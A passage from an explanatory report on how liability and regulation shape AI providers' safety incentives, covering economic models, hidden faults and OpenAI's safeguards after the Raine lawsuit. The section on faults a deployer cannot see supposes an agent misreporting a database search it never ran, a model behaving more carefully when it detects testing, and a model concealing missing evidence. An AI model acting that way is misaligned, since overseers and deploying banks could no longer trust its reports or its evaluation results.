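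Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, some weak rule for the specialist always has this effect as long as both companies get a share of the revenue. A stricter rule that covers both companies can benefit everyone. If the general-purpose company must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, final safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies would not reach these levels voluntarily, because the specialist moves last and would gain by spending less than it promised.

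The result depends on the assumptions that buyers notice safety and pay for it, that the regulator enforces its rule perfectly, and that the rule requires less than the companies would have delivered without it. It also depends on the specialist being able to replace the safety work that the general-purpose company leaves out.

That last assumption often fails for a bank. It can add filters and human review to catch wrong answers, but it cannot retrain the model. If the bank could not meet its supervisor's standard without the provider's help, the provider would lose the sale. Backfiring is therefore most plausible for faults that a deployer can patch.

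In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for the downstream firms either changes nothing or increases investment. The provider never invests less, so the standard does not backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference to the simpler costs in the earlier model and to its treatment of competition and bargaining.

When the price is set probably matters too. In Tsoy's model, the provider sets its fee after it has invested, so a less safe AI model earns it less. This is closer to the case of a bank buying a finished AI model. In the earlier model, the companies fix their shares before the investment, which is closer to the case of a bank that receives new versions under an existing contract. Both economic models are theoretical, and neither measures the actual effect of bank guidance.

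### Faults that a deployer cannot see

The incentives discussed so far depend on somebody discovering the failure. This is often realistic for wrong answers, because a refused applicant may complain, a doctor may notice a drug that nobody mentioned, or a lender may see its refusal rate rise.

Some alignment faults are much harder to notice. Suppose an agent like the one FIS sells reported that it had searched a payments database it had never opened. The investigator would see a file that looked complete and convincing. A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave more carefully than it does in real use. The bank's validation would then give the bank false confidence.

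The formula can include this if the provider's share of the harm is multiplied by *d*, the probability that someone discovers the loss and traces it to the model. If *d* is 10%, the $20 million fix reduces the provider's capped liability by only $450,000 a year. Even if the provider were liable for all the harm, it would save only $9 million a year, so it would still have no financial reason to make the fix. Courts could award ten times the loss whenever they found such a fault, but few would do so without proof of serious misconduct.

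The other incentives weaken in the same way. Lenders will not pay more for honesty they cannot check, and a provider's reputation does not suffer from a fault that nobody finds. Stronger liability for visible errors could even draw researchers away from hidden errors, because fixes that reduce claims would be easier to justify.

Providers also use the models themselves, which gives them another reason to fix hidden faults. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, there was no bank or hospital to absorb the loss. A provider that trains its own agents not to deceive its staff will probably also make the version it sells more honest.

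This protects banks and hospitals less well against hidden faults that appear only in their kind of work. For example, a provider's engineers might never notice that a model conceals missing evidence in money-laundering cases. The split is likely to do the most damage with faults like these, because the provider does not suffer from them and its customers cannot see them.

### OpenAI's safeguards after the Raine lawsuit

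A lawsuit over a teenager's death gives some indication of how a laboratory responds to a direct claim. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Their claims included negligence and strict product liability. On the day they filed the suit, OpenAI published a blog post about helping people, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

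Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI planned to strengthen its safeguards for long conversations and make it easier to reach emergency services. According to Futurism, OpenAI later introduced parental controls and a new default model meant to detect signs of distress more accurately. Futurism called the parental controls flimsy.

The timing fits a response to either the lawsuit or the publicity. OpenAI may also have started some of the work before the lawsuit, since new safeguards take time to design. The case is a poor guide to how a provider would treat a bank, because no deployer stood between OpenAI and the family, and a bank's claim would usually be private and limited to a year's fees.

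The family's lawyers also alleged to Time that OpenAI had tested the model for a week instead of months because it wanted to launch before Google's Gemini. OpenAI did not respond to Time's request for comment.

If the allegation is true, the cost of safety work includes the sales a provider loses while it tests. Suppose another month of testing would save the 100 lenders $90 million but cost the provider $100 million in profit. Even a provider liable for the lenders' entire loss would release the model early.

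European law may soon allow a better test of whether liability changes how providers work, because the new Product Liability Directive covers injured patients but not borrowers with purely financial losses. If liability does matter, providers should start to put more effort into testing their models for medical errors than for lending errors. Researchers would have to separate that effect from the effects of the AI Act's requirements and of the greater publicity that injuries attract.
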